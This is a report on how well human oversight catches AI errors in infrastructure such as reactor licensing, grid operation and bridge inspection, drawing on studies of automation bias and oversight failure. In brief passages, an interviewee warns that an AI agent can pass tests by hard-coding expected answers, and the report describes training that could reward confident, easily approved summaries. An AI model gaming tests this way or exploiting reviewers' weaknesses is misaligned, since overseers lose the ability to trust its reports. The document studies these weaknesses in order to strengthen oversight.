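People keep control of the acts that bind the regulator or the applicant. A named person must sign before the regulator issues a formal request or a safety evaluation, and before the applicant submits an application. The signatory sees a summary of the proposed action and can reject it with a reason. Dave and colleagues call this checkpoint "human on the loop", but most people would call it "human in the loop", because the action can't take effect without the signature. The routine exchanges do have a human on the loop, since authorised reviewers can watch the messages and intervene, but the agents don't wait for them.

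One of the sample answers shows the risk of that arrangement. The applicant's agent reported a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a measurement window of 100 seconds and less than one false alarm a day. But a day contains 864 such windows, which at that rate would produce almost nine false alarms. There may be an explanation, such as a rule that several windows must agree before an alarm sounds, but the regulator's agent did not ask for one. The exchange was closed as resolved without anyone's signature. The system requires agents to cite sources for binding statements, which helps to expose invented facts but may not reveal that two figures are inconsistent.

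The larger savings in the study come from a mathematical model of a review with 4,000 questions. In the model, the agents would shorten the review from 42 months to 15 and cut its cost from $89 million to between $21 million and $44 million. The researchers estimated how much work AI could take over. In their middle scenario, a complex question that now takes 120 hours of human work would take about 34.

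The projected timetable also depends on how fast people can review the agents' drafts. In the model, experts complete 12.5 reviews a day for complex questions and three a day for entirely new kinds of problem. If they completed only half as many, the projected total would rise to nearly 20 months, exceeding the 18-month limit that a 2025 executive order set for licensing new reactors. An agency under pressure to meet that limit could be tempted to speed up the reviews, even though people are there to review the drafts carefully.

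Dave and colleagues base their optimism partly on an analysis of 1,236 licensing documents, 95 per cent of which were not held up by outside obstacles such as missing data from a supplier. They infer that agents could handle much of this work. But a question without such obstacles can still be hard. Under the study's classification, 57 per cent of the questions needed deep engineering analysis and another 7 per cent raised new kinds of problem.

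Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, warn that AI could erode the skills of regulatory staff as well as plant operators. Their account of the 2011 Fukushima accident shows why early decisions deserve expert attention. The height of the seawall and the position of the emergency generators, both settled before construction began, made the accident more severe. A regulator that hands routine questions to AI agents would still need people who can spot this kind of problem behind an answer that looks routine.

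### Operation: choosing a plan for an overloaded grid

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses the GridOptions tool to prevent power lines from overloading. Operators can reduce the load on a line by changing how power flows through substations. Lines in a substation connect to heavy conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler separates the lines into groups, which sends power along different routes. Rerouting power this way costs much less than redispatch, in which the grid company pays power stations to change their output.

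The difficulty is the number of possible combinations. The first version of GridOptions covers nine substations. If each had four configurations, one with its coupler closed and three with it open, there would be 262,144 combinations for a single moment. The designers allow at most three open couplers at once, which would reduce this to 2,620. A plan must also specify the configurations for each part of the day, because demand, sunshine and wind change.

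Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024), in *C2 - GridOptions Tool*, describe how the tool generates its plans:

1. It uses a fast approximation to calculate the power flows for every permitted configuration and period, both with all equipment working and after the failure of any one part.
2. It discards configurations that would overload a line and favours those that remain usable for many hours.
3. It treats the day as a network of possible changes from one configuration to another and finds the sequences with the lowest total cost. "Cost" here combines line loading with the amount of switching. The tool repeats the search with many different weights for each.
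4. It groups similar plans and keeps about 20 to 30 that differ from one another.
5. It checks these with the more accurate simulator that TenneT uses in its normal work.

A simplified example shows why the tool tries different weights. Suppose plan A has a loading cost of 5 and needs four switching actions, while plan B has a loading cost of 9 and needs one. If both factors have equal weight, A is better because its total is lower, at 9 against 10. If switching counts double, B is better, at 11 against 13. The right weight may depend on information the tool lacks, such as a technician's report that a switch is unreliable.

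GridOptions leaves the final ranking to the operator and takes no action on the grid. Its main screen lists the plans and shows, for each period, the highest line loading, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark values above warning thresholds. The operator can sort and filter the plans, examine the effect of each possible failure and see which switches would change.

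These methods are mostly conventional optimisation. The first version relied on exhaustive calculation and route-finding, with machine learning as a possible way to speed it up later. Its developers and other researchers still count it as AI. Either way, an operator faces much the same problem in judging a plan made by somebody else's software.

In the first live deployment, Viebahn and colleagues had the tool test a fixed shortlist of plans against the next day's forecast rather than give operators new plans every day. Operators need to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they use it, and a new set each evening could overwhelm them. The calculations for new plans also took too long. The developers search historical data for better plans and update the shortlist perhaps once a month, after discussing the candidates with operators. People therefore judge each plan twice, once without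 time pressure when it joins the list and again on the evening when someone may use it.

This arrangement is less flexible, since the best plan for an unusual day may not be on the list. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a tool that is new to its users. A bridge owner could similarly agree on a short list of standard responses to common defects and reserve unusual repairs for a specialist.

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. On one day, a plan that changed only two substations removed all but one of the predicted overloads. These figures measure the quality of the plans, not how often operators chose a suitable plan, rejected a bad one or overlooked a better one.

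Operators also cannot choose a good plan that the tool has failed to find. Choosing weights at random guarantees the best results only with a very large number of samples. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) notes that earlier research offered no exact method for finding the best trade-offs across a whole day. Without an exact answer to compare against, operators and developers cannot tell how much a shortlist leaves out.

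Faster methods are becoming available. *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes a planner that learns by trial and error. In tests on historical TenneT data, it produced day-ahead plans in four to seven minutes. This speed would remove much of the waiting, but operators would still need time to understand the plans.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* comes from AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic. It places GridOptions at the most cautious of three levels, "AI-assisted full human control". At the next level, joint decision-making, people and the AI can each act while keeping each other informed. GridOptions leaves operators in full control because they had always devised and carried out their own plans, and the paper recommends changing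 their role gradually. Before the tool gains more autonomy, it should demonstrate that it is reliable, works under disturbed conditions and can explain its results. GridOptions does not yet measure the uncertainty of its plans. Operators also cannot enter a plan of their own and compare it with the tool's, though doing so would help them test their assumptions and learn.

Operators in the project's other sectors make similar choices but have different amounts of time to make them. A railway dispatcher may have to reroute trains soon after a breakdown. Air traffic planners can adjust flights and staffing up to seven days ahead, so they have plenty of time to review an AI's proposals. A controller who keeps aircraft apart on the day has far less. The paper presents these as settings for AI assistance and does not report trials with operators.

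*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes a dispatcher who checks the power grid every five minutes and receives a recommended action, along with its predicted effect and the AI's confidence in it. The dispatcher can accept the recommendation, ask for an explanation or look for another action, either with the AI's help or in a separate simulation. The researchers tested the AI in a simulated grid by falsifying or removing some of the measurements it received. No human dispatcher took part, so the results don't show whether one would have noticed the corrupted data.

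*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis based partly on observation of TenneT's control room, found that operators could receive recommendations from GridOptions but still could not work through a problem with it. They also had to gather information from many separate systems under growing time pressure. NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, reports that existing tools for choosing grid configurations are less effective in control rooms because their user interfaces are minimal.

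### Maintenance: measuring inspection with human review

None of the design, licensing and grid studies reports how often the AI and the person together miss a real problem, which is the figure that matters most in maintenance. An inspection trial has to measure both the miss rate (the share of real defects that the inspection fails to report) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound places that it reports as defective).

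Suppose the owner of the invented bridge checks 2,000 places by hand and finds serious defects at 50 of them. The AI model has flagged 45 of those 50, along with 195 of the other 1,950. The engineer then reviews all 240 flagged places.

| | Serious defects | Sound places |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 50 | 1,950 |
| Flagged by the model | 45 | 195 |
| Still flagged after the engineer's review | 42 | 19 |
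| Error rate of the model alone | 10% missed | 10% false alarms |
| Error rate after review | 16% missed | About 1% false alarms |

The review removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, which saves much unnecessary work. But it also raises the miss rate, because the engineer dismissed three real defects and had no chance to find the five the model overlooked. Her review could lower the miss rate only if it also covered places the model had not flagged, such as those in the random sample of photographs described earlier.

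A useful trial would therefore compare the engineer alone, the model alone and the two together on the same structures. It would also need a careful hands-on inspection to establish which defects were real. Such inspections are expensive, and serious defects are rare. Even with 50 serious defects, a measured miss rate of 16 per cent would be compatible with a true rate from about 8 to 29 per cent. The owner of a single bridge might never collect enough cases without pooling results with other owners.

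Pooling data raises questions of ownership. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed a consultant on underwater vehicles that photograph and scan offshore energy fields. One company may make the sensor, another the vehicle, and a third may operate the vehicle and manage the data, while the energy company regards images of its field as its own. The consultant said every large energy company has a different answer to who owns the data. Without an agreement, the people who need old images to check for missed defects may have no right to use them.

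The consultant also recalled that engineers had extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating its cycle of controlled tests. In the next test, the $5 million vehicle strayed off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. The consultant blamed the skipped tests, not autonomy itself. The incident shows the value of an emergency stop and of testing in a controlled place. However, it concerns navigation, and Bosch and colleagues give no miss or false-alarm rates for the images such vehicles collect.

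### From approving each output to supervision

Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 about trust in generative AI. Six worked in safety-critical or regulated fields (telecoms, defence, underwater vehicles, cars, banking and renewable energy), eight in software services for businesses, three in government or other national organisations, and one in crew planning for airlines. The interviews mainly concerned software development, and the participant list includes nobody from a bridge owner, a railway or a power-grid operator. The interviews are a guide to expectations across industry, but they do not establish what is safe for a particular asset.

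Nearly all of them treated human approval as the norm for now, and many expected to move towards supervision. The underwater-vehicle consultant wanted people in the loop at the start and proposed to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. A bank's policy required human approval for all its AI systems. In defence, national law required human responsibility for lethal decisions, whatever the technology could do.

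None of the participants described an organisation in which people only set the aims and limits while AI worked with little supervision. An architect of driver-assistance systems for cars was especially doubtful, saying that the industry lacked methods to show that AI systems had met its target of no more than one failure in 100 million hours. To show this with 95 per cent confidence from operating experience alone, a fleet would need a total of about 300 million hours without a failure, equivalent to one car driving continuously for some 34,000 years.

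Bosch and colleagues propose that an organisation should give AI only as much authority as its other safeguards can support, which they call the alignment hypothesis. Too much authority creates risks that nobody can control, while safeguards far beyond what the AI's tasks require waste time and money. They name four safeguards, and the right-hand column shows what each might mean for a bridge owner who wants to let the model defer minor repairs by itself.

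| Safeguard | Evidence the bridge owner could seek |
|---|---|
| Assurance, meaning the ways of checking that the system works | Miss and false-alarm rates from hands-on inspections, with further checks after the change |
| Trustworthy data | Images of known origin and quality, from bridges of similar material and age |
| Containment, meaning limits on what the AI can affect | A test in which the model tries to defer a major repair and the software blocks it |
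| Human oversight | A trial in which the engineer notices a wrong deferral and reverses it in time |

The researchers derived the hypothesis from the interviews and have not tested it with measurements. The hypothesis gives no thresholds, so each organisation would have to decide how low the miss rate must be. That decision should come before the trial, because an owner who has already paid for the software may be inclined to accept whatever rate it achieves.

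Several participants described ways the evidence could mislead. One warned that an AI agent can pass a test by writing the expected answer into its code without solving the problem. A telecoms architect recommended using separate AI systems to produce work and to check it, since a system that does both may repeat its own mistake. For the bridge, the owner could test the model on defects that the provider has never seen and have someone other than the provider mark the results.

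The speed of feedback also matters. The airline specialist found AI most valuable for real-time recovery from disruption, where results appear within seconds, and least valuable for monthly planning, where they take weeks. The bridge engineer may wait years for feedback on a deferred repair, so a long period without complaints proves little.

She could still gather evidence for a limited change. If site visits confirmed 300 of the model's minor deferrals in a row, the owner could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent were wrong. At 150 deferrals a year, this would take two years, and the result would apply only to that version of the model and to bridges in similar condition. If the provider replaced the model in the meantime, the owner would have to decide how much of the old evidence still counted, and might need to go back to approving every deferral until there was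 new evidence.

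## How reliably do human reviewers catch AI errors?

People who work with an AI system usually do better than people working alone, but often worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

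The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI outperformed people. One group of researchers tested this on different tasks, using the same interface and an equally accurate AI. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

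In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the engineer does on the hypothetical bridge. The owner could test the engineer and the model separately and together to help decide which may overrule the other. The model might be better at finding hairline cracks, and the engineer better at judging whether a crack threatens the structure.

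*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI, using 420 mostly newer papers. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, people working with AI scored 0.35 lower than the better of the people alone or the AI alone. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this does not establish that dividing the work caused the improvement. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

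Neither meta-analysis gives a figure that a grid operator or bridge owner could apply directly. The experiments varied widely in their tasks and results, and an overall score does not measure how many of the AI's errors the person caught.

### Experiments with known errors

Researchers can insert errors deliberately and count how many the reviewers catch. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises one such experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, which resembles the bridge engineer's work because it involved judging images. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent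 when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

The exact percentages probably don't apply to bridges, because the suggestions were all correct at first and then wrong unusually often, and because an engineer who doubts a photograph can visit the structure. But there is little reason to expect engineers to be immune to this effect, and the results suggest that experience reduces it without removing it.

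General training in AI does not remove automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could choose to consult ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent did. Doctors whose version contained deliberate, clinically significant errors had significantly lower diagnostic scores. A plant operator who consults a chatbot about an unfamiliar fault would be in a similar position, although the operator could also take measurements.

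Some evidence suggests that trained staff are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the studies with stronger bias used online volunteers with little reason to be careful. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification and then saw advice that might contradict it. Cadets at the US Military Academy switched to follow incorrect advice at a rate of 3.9 per cent, compared with 9.0 per cent for the general public. Infrastructure staff may therefore do better than volunteers, but the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task and still accepted many wrong suggestions.

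In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied where a review fails by asking 36 programmers to complete short tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automated checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent.

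| Stage of the review | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Examined a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26, plus 2 fixed by other routes |

Most reviewers made an effort, but many ran checks that could not have exposed the problem, such as rerunning the supplied example. Five saw evidence of the problem but misread it. In 79 per cent of the failures, the reviewer rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. A bridge owner therefore could not judge the quality of a review by asking the engineer how confident she was.

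The participants were aged 19 to 35, and some said the tasks felt unimportant. Engineers checking software for a railway signal would presumably take more care. They might still assume that code is safe because it has passed its tests, especially if they didn't write the tests.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes live X-ray experiments that people and AI agents ran together, the setting closest to an operating plant. The human caught 12 per cent of the subordinate agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26 per cent in the third. The agents also checked one another, so the remaining errors did not necessarily go uncorrected. The agents often found problems in code and logs, whereas the human noticed when results made no physical sense. A power-plant operator could likewise recognise that a reported temperature is impossible,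 even if the software that produced it ran without a fault.

### When review adds errors

A reviewer can also overturn correct decisions. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions about marks on bridges, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 60 of the errors but wrongly overturns 198 (2 per cent) of the 9,900 correct decisions.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's errors that remain | 100 | 40 |
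| Correct decisions wrongly overturned | 0 | 198 |
| Total errors | 100 | 238 |

The reviewer more than doubles the number of errors, even though she catches most of the AI's mistakes and leaves 98 per cent of its correct decisions alone. She would reduce the total only if she overturned fewer than 60 of the 9,900 correct decisions, or about 0.6 per cent.

In general, let e be the AI's error rate, d the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct decisions she wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

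f × (1 − e) < d × e.

The limit on f becomes stricter as the AI improves. If the AI made only ten errors in 10,000 decisions and the reviewer still corrected 60 per cent of them, she would add more errors than she removed if she overturned more than about 0.06 per cent of the correct decisions. This is one way that adding a person to a very accurate system can make it worse.

Counting errors treats them all as equally serious, but a review that adds errors overall can still save money. Suppose, as in the earlier referral example, that a missed defect costs £20,000, an unnecessary site visit costs £2,500 and each review costs £50. The 60 corrections save £1.2 million. If every wrongful override leads only to a site visit, the 198 overrides cost £495,000, and reviewing all 10,000 decisions costs £500,000. The review therefore leaves the owner £205,000 better off.

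The review would lose money if just one of the 198 overrides cancelled an urgent repair and led to a £1 million failure. An owner therefore needs to count wrongly cancelled repairs as well as missed defects and false alarms.

### Automation bias

People can fail to catch an error for several reasons, and each calls for a different response. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains in its review of earlier research that automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A person may follow incorrect advice, which is an error of commission, or miss a problem that the system did not flag, which is an error of omission. The bridge engineer would make the first mistake by accepting the label "stain" on a photograph of a crack, and the second by never examining an unmarked beam.

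The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable attitude towards AI. The participants were not checking infrastructure, but the finding supports requiring the same paperwork from a bridge engineer whether or not she agrees with the model.

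Designers often try to counter automation bias by having the AI explain its output, with mixed results. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. In their 2026 update, they found that people gained more from generative AI when it explained itself, but this does not show that people became better at rejecting its errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased AI answers sharply reduced the benefit to less experienced doctors, and showing them more of the AI's reasoning did not restore it.

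*Trusting the Tool* reviews research that may explain the disagreement. It suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, if the AI outlines a crack beside a scale, the engineer can measure it, but a fluent paragraph about why the mark resembles a stain may only make the wrong answer more persuasive.

### Falling vigilance when errors are rare

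Even a sceptical reviewer can stop noticing rare errors. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises decades of research in which observers became worse at detecting a signal the rarer it was and the longer they watched for it. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a dangerous defect and an engineer spends a minute on each photograph, she will review photographs for an average of almost 17 hours between defects.

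The programming experiment suggests that attention can fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a failure the checks had exposed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

Most experiments contain far more errors than reviewers of a mature system would see. The radiologists saw wrong suggestions in 30 per cent of the later cases. Researchers would need 100,000 cases to observe 100 errors at a rate of one in 1,000, and few experts have time to judge that many. Published catch rates may therefore be too high for infrastructure, where both serious defects and serious AI errors may be rare.

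### Too little time

Even alert, sceptical reviewers need time to investigate. In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. In the successful reviews, they spent 62 per cent of the time not typing, compared with 43 per cent in the others, and may have used that time to read and think. An owner who judged reviewers by how much they typed could therefore overlook their most useful work.

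The comparison does not prove that longer reviews catch more errors. Participants chose when to move on, and some of the extra time may have gone into repairing defects they had already found. A proper test would randomly assign time limits. The bridge owner could run one by giving engineers three minutes for some batches of photographs and six for others, with the same number of known defects in each. Without such a test, the effect of halving the review time on an infrastructure engineer's accuracy remains unknown.

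### No independent information

Time and attention help a reviewer little if the faulty system is their only source of information. The blackout of 14 August 2003 is an example, although it did not involve AI. It cut power to 50 million people in the United States and Canada, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes how operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, relied on software to alert them when equipment failed and did not know that the alarms had stopped working.

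| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software fails. The system has no alarm for a failure of the alarms. |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company, AEP, calls about a line that briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy has no record of it. |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails. An automatic page alerts technical staff, who do not tell the control room. |
| 15:05 | A high-voltage line touches a tree and disconnects. |
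| 15:08 | Technical staff restart the main server and believe they have solved the problem, but the alarms remain frozen. |
| 15:32 | A second high-voltage line disconnects after touching a tree. |
| 15:41 | A third line disconnects. |
| 15:42 | A control-room operator tells the technical staff that the alarms are not working. |
| About 16:06 | The cascade of failures begins. |

The alarm system was silent for almost an hour and a half, just as it would have been if the grid were healthy. Some paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines, and the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed. The rest of the system still collected valid measurements for most of this time, so operators could have searched the screens by hand if they had known they needed to.

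The operators also received independent reports of possible line failures and overloads from AEP, other grid organisations and a nuclear plant. They compared these reports with their own outdated picture of the grid and discounted them. After AEP's first call, an operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant without investigating the discrepancy.

The regional coordinator, MISO, could have provided a second check, but its own analysis tool was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. An analyst had switched off the tool's automatic runs to fix a data problem, then forgot to switch them back on before going to lunch. Working alarms would have given the operators a chance to act, but they might not have prevented the blackout, because overgrown trees and inadequate planning also contributed to it.

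The case applies directly to AI oversight because it concerns real operators and a tool that failed without appearing to. Suppose the bridge's drone fails to upload the photographs of one span. The model finds no defects in that span, so the engineer sees an empty list of defects, just as she would for a sound span. The software could prevent this confusion by showing how many photographs it received and analysed for each span, and by raising an alarm through a separate system if the number is too low.

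### The case against relying on human review

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that people generally cannot do what governments ask of overseers. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found three approaches: restricting decisions made solely by a machine, requiring that people can overrule the machine, and demanding "meaningful" oversight.

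Green finds each approach inadequate. A nominal human role can satisfy a ban on fully automated decisions. People who can overrule an algorithm often do so wrongly. For example, American judges have frequently rejected algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. Policies that require meaningful oversight do not define it and tend to rely on explanations and warnings that have not reliably worked. An organisation may adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

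Green's second objection is that ineffective review makes a flawed system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score in sentencing if they also used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it can change decisions, and in that case the score itself needs to be reliable. The promise of human review allowed the court to avoid the question of whether it was. Such a promise can also shift blame from those who chose the system to those who operate it.

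The argument is strongest where the reviewer has the same information as a more accurate AI, and weaker where she has information the AI lacks, such as the route heavy lorries will take next month. Much of Green's evidence also comes from courts and policing, where people may disagree about the right outcome, whereas an engineer can often settle a disagreement by measuring a crack. Removing the AI would not necessarily reduce errors, given the finding that people perform better with AI than without it.

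Green would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. Green does not propose removing people, but would give algorithms a larger role where they are trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. On the bridge, this might favour automating crack measurement but not the decision to close the road during an evacuation.

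This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the AI, which seems right for a decision that could endanger the public. However, the approval would have to be renewed whenever the model was replaced. If that happened every four years, the bridge would need about 25 reviews over its 100-year life. A safety regulator might be better equipped than a public meeting to examine the technical evidence, but the public could still decide what risks and delays are acceptable.

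Mitchell and colleagues extend the criticism to AI agents, which may take many steps before producing a result. An overseer has to follow plans, tool calls and intermediate results that appear faster than a person can read them. Repeated requests for permission cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", partly because people who leave a task to AI get less practice at the skills they need to check it.

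Organisations depend heavily on such reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, of which 74 per cent relied primarily on human evaluation. Mitchell and colleagues warn that weak review could also affect the AI if developers train it on users' approvals. If the bridge model's provider treats every rank the engineer accepts as correct, the next version learns from any errors she accepts, and she accepts more when she is tired. Training could also favour confident summaries that are easy to approve over careful ones that make her stop and think.

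Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent needs authority to act. Their paper is a position statement, and the feedback loop it describes is still a hypothesis. There is more evidence for the effects on attention, including the programmers' rapid return to superficial checks. The paper does not show that every form of oversight fails, and it recommends planted errors, independent judgements and automated checks.

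### Remedies and the evidence for them

An organisation can plant test errors by inserting known mistakes into the AI's output and recording whether the reviewer notices them. This would reveal weak review before a real error caused harm. The programming experiment offers indirect evidence that planting errors could also improve reviewers' performance. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. But the experiment had no comparison group that worked without seeing results, so practice may explain some or all of the gain.

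The test errors also need to be numerous and realistic. If the engineer catches 15 of 20 planted defects, her true catch rate could be from about 51 to 91 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If she catches 75 of 100, the range narrows to about 65 to 83 per cent. Detection rates for individual programming defects ranged from 8 to 75 per cent, so an owner who planted only obvious cracks would overestimate the engineer's ability. The software must also remove every planted defect before it triggers a real repair or conceals a real hazard.

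Experiments more directly support having people judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Green and *Trusting the Tool* both cite studies in which this improved decisions or reduced over-reliance. Bad advice can still mislead people who judge first. Every participant in *What is Human in Judgment?* made an initial identification, and some still switched to a wrong answer. Judging first also provides a record of how the engineer performs without the model.

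Support for independent sensors comes mainly from engineering logic and accidents. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that human-AI systems are most dangerous when the person and the AI make the same error. On the bridge, a strain gauge on a beam could reveal damage that neither the model nor the engineer can see in a photograph. The 2003 operators already had independent reports and ignored them, so the owner also needs a rule for what to do when sources disagree. For example, the rule could require a site visit after an unexplained strain reading, even if the photographs look normal.

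There is evidence that selective review, such as the referral rule described earlier, saves work when the cases are selected well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of cases and the other 29.6 per cent, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases. However, 76 per cent would be far too low for many infrastructure decisions.

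A randomised trial with trained professionals supports automated checks. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained serious errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on three other AI models' ratings of the advice. This group's diagnostic scores were significantly higher. Because the doctors received both kinds of information, the trial cannot show the effect of the traffic light alone.

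A similar warning might help a bridge engineer decide which ranks to question, provided the checking models do not tend to miss the same errors as the main model. But a passed check can also discourage further checks. One programmer in the silent-defect experiment said that when the automated checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." The bridge software could reduce that risk by showing what each check covered, for example that it compared a crack's width with the previous photograph but could not assess its depth.

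## Why does oversight weaken over an asset's life?

A bridge owner who sets up good oversight this year still has to maintain it for a century. Over that time, engineers retire, providers replace their models, cameras wear out and the owner may sell the bridge. Each change damages a different part of oversight, often while the AI keeps producing output.

### What changes while the bridge stays in place

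| Change | What the overseer loses | What would reveal the loss |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer leaves | The reasons for past decisions, and a sense of where the model tends to err | Asking her successor to explain a sample of deferred repairs |
| The provider updates the model | Evidence of accuracy, which came from the old version | Running both versions on the same photographs |
| The provider closes or withdraws the model | The means to correct the model, or to run it at all | A trial week without the provider's servers |
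| Cameras and sensors age | Reliable information about the bridge | Photographing a test card with lines of known width |
| Traffic and climate change | The match between the bridge and the model's training data | Comparing the ranking with a recent hands-on inspection |
| The bridge changes hands | Clear authority to override the model or close a lane | A practice emergency that tests who responds |

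If lorries become heavier, a crack that was harmless when engineers labelled the training photographs may need urgent repair, but the model will still rank it as before. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in six other countries warn that drift can also follow a change in the process that a model monitors. Operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI designed for statistically predictable uncertainty struggles with crises that exceed its training assumptions, as a record flood might.

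When several things change at once, it is difficult to tell which one affected the results. If the owner installs new cameras in the same month as a new model and the number of reported urgent defects doubles, the cause could be the cameras, the model or deterioration in the concrete. Running the old model on the new photographs would help show whether the new model was responsible, provided the owner still has a working copy of the old one.

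### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

Automation can also erode the skills of operators who stay. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator took over when something went wrong. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring the process may control it by hand no better than a beginner. Such an operator may overcorrect, then struggle to tell whether the plant is responding to a fault or to the operator's own adjustment. Yet operators usually take over because the process is already behaving abnormally, when controlling it takes more skill than usual.

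Diagnosing a fault also takes knowledge that people build by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge thought that classroom teaching without practice would leave operators with little they could understand or remember. The first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand, and they relied on skills that later generations would have no chance to acquire. Bainbridge saw an irony in this, because the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

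The same could happen with the invented bridge. Its first engineer may have inspected concrete for 20 years before using the model, while the third may never have ranked a span's defects without it. Mitchell and colleagues worry that users of AI agents, too, may never develop the knowledge they need to intervene.

Bainbridge wrote about control rooms, where seconds can matter. A bridge engineer usually has days to decide, so slow reactions are less of a problem for her, but she still needs practice judging which cracks are dangerous.

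### Measured loss of skill

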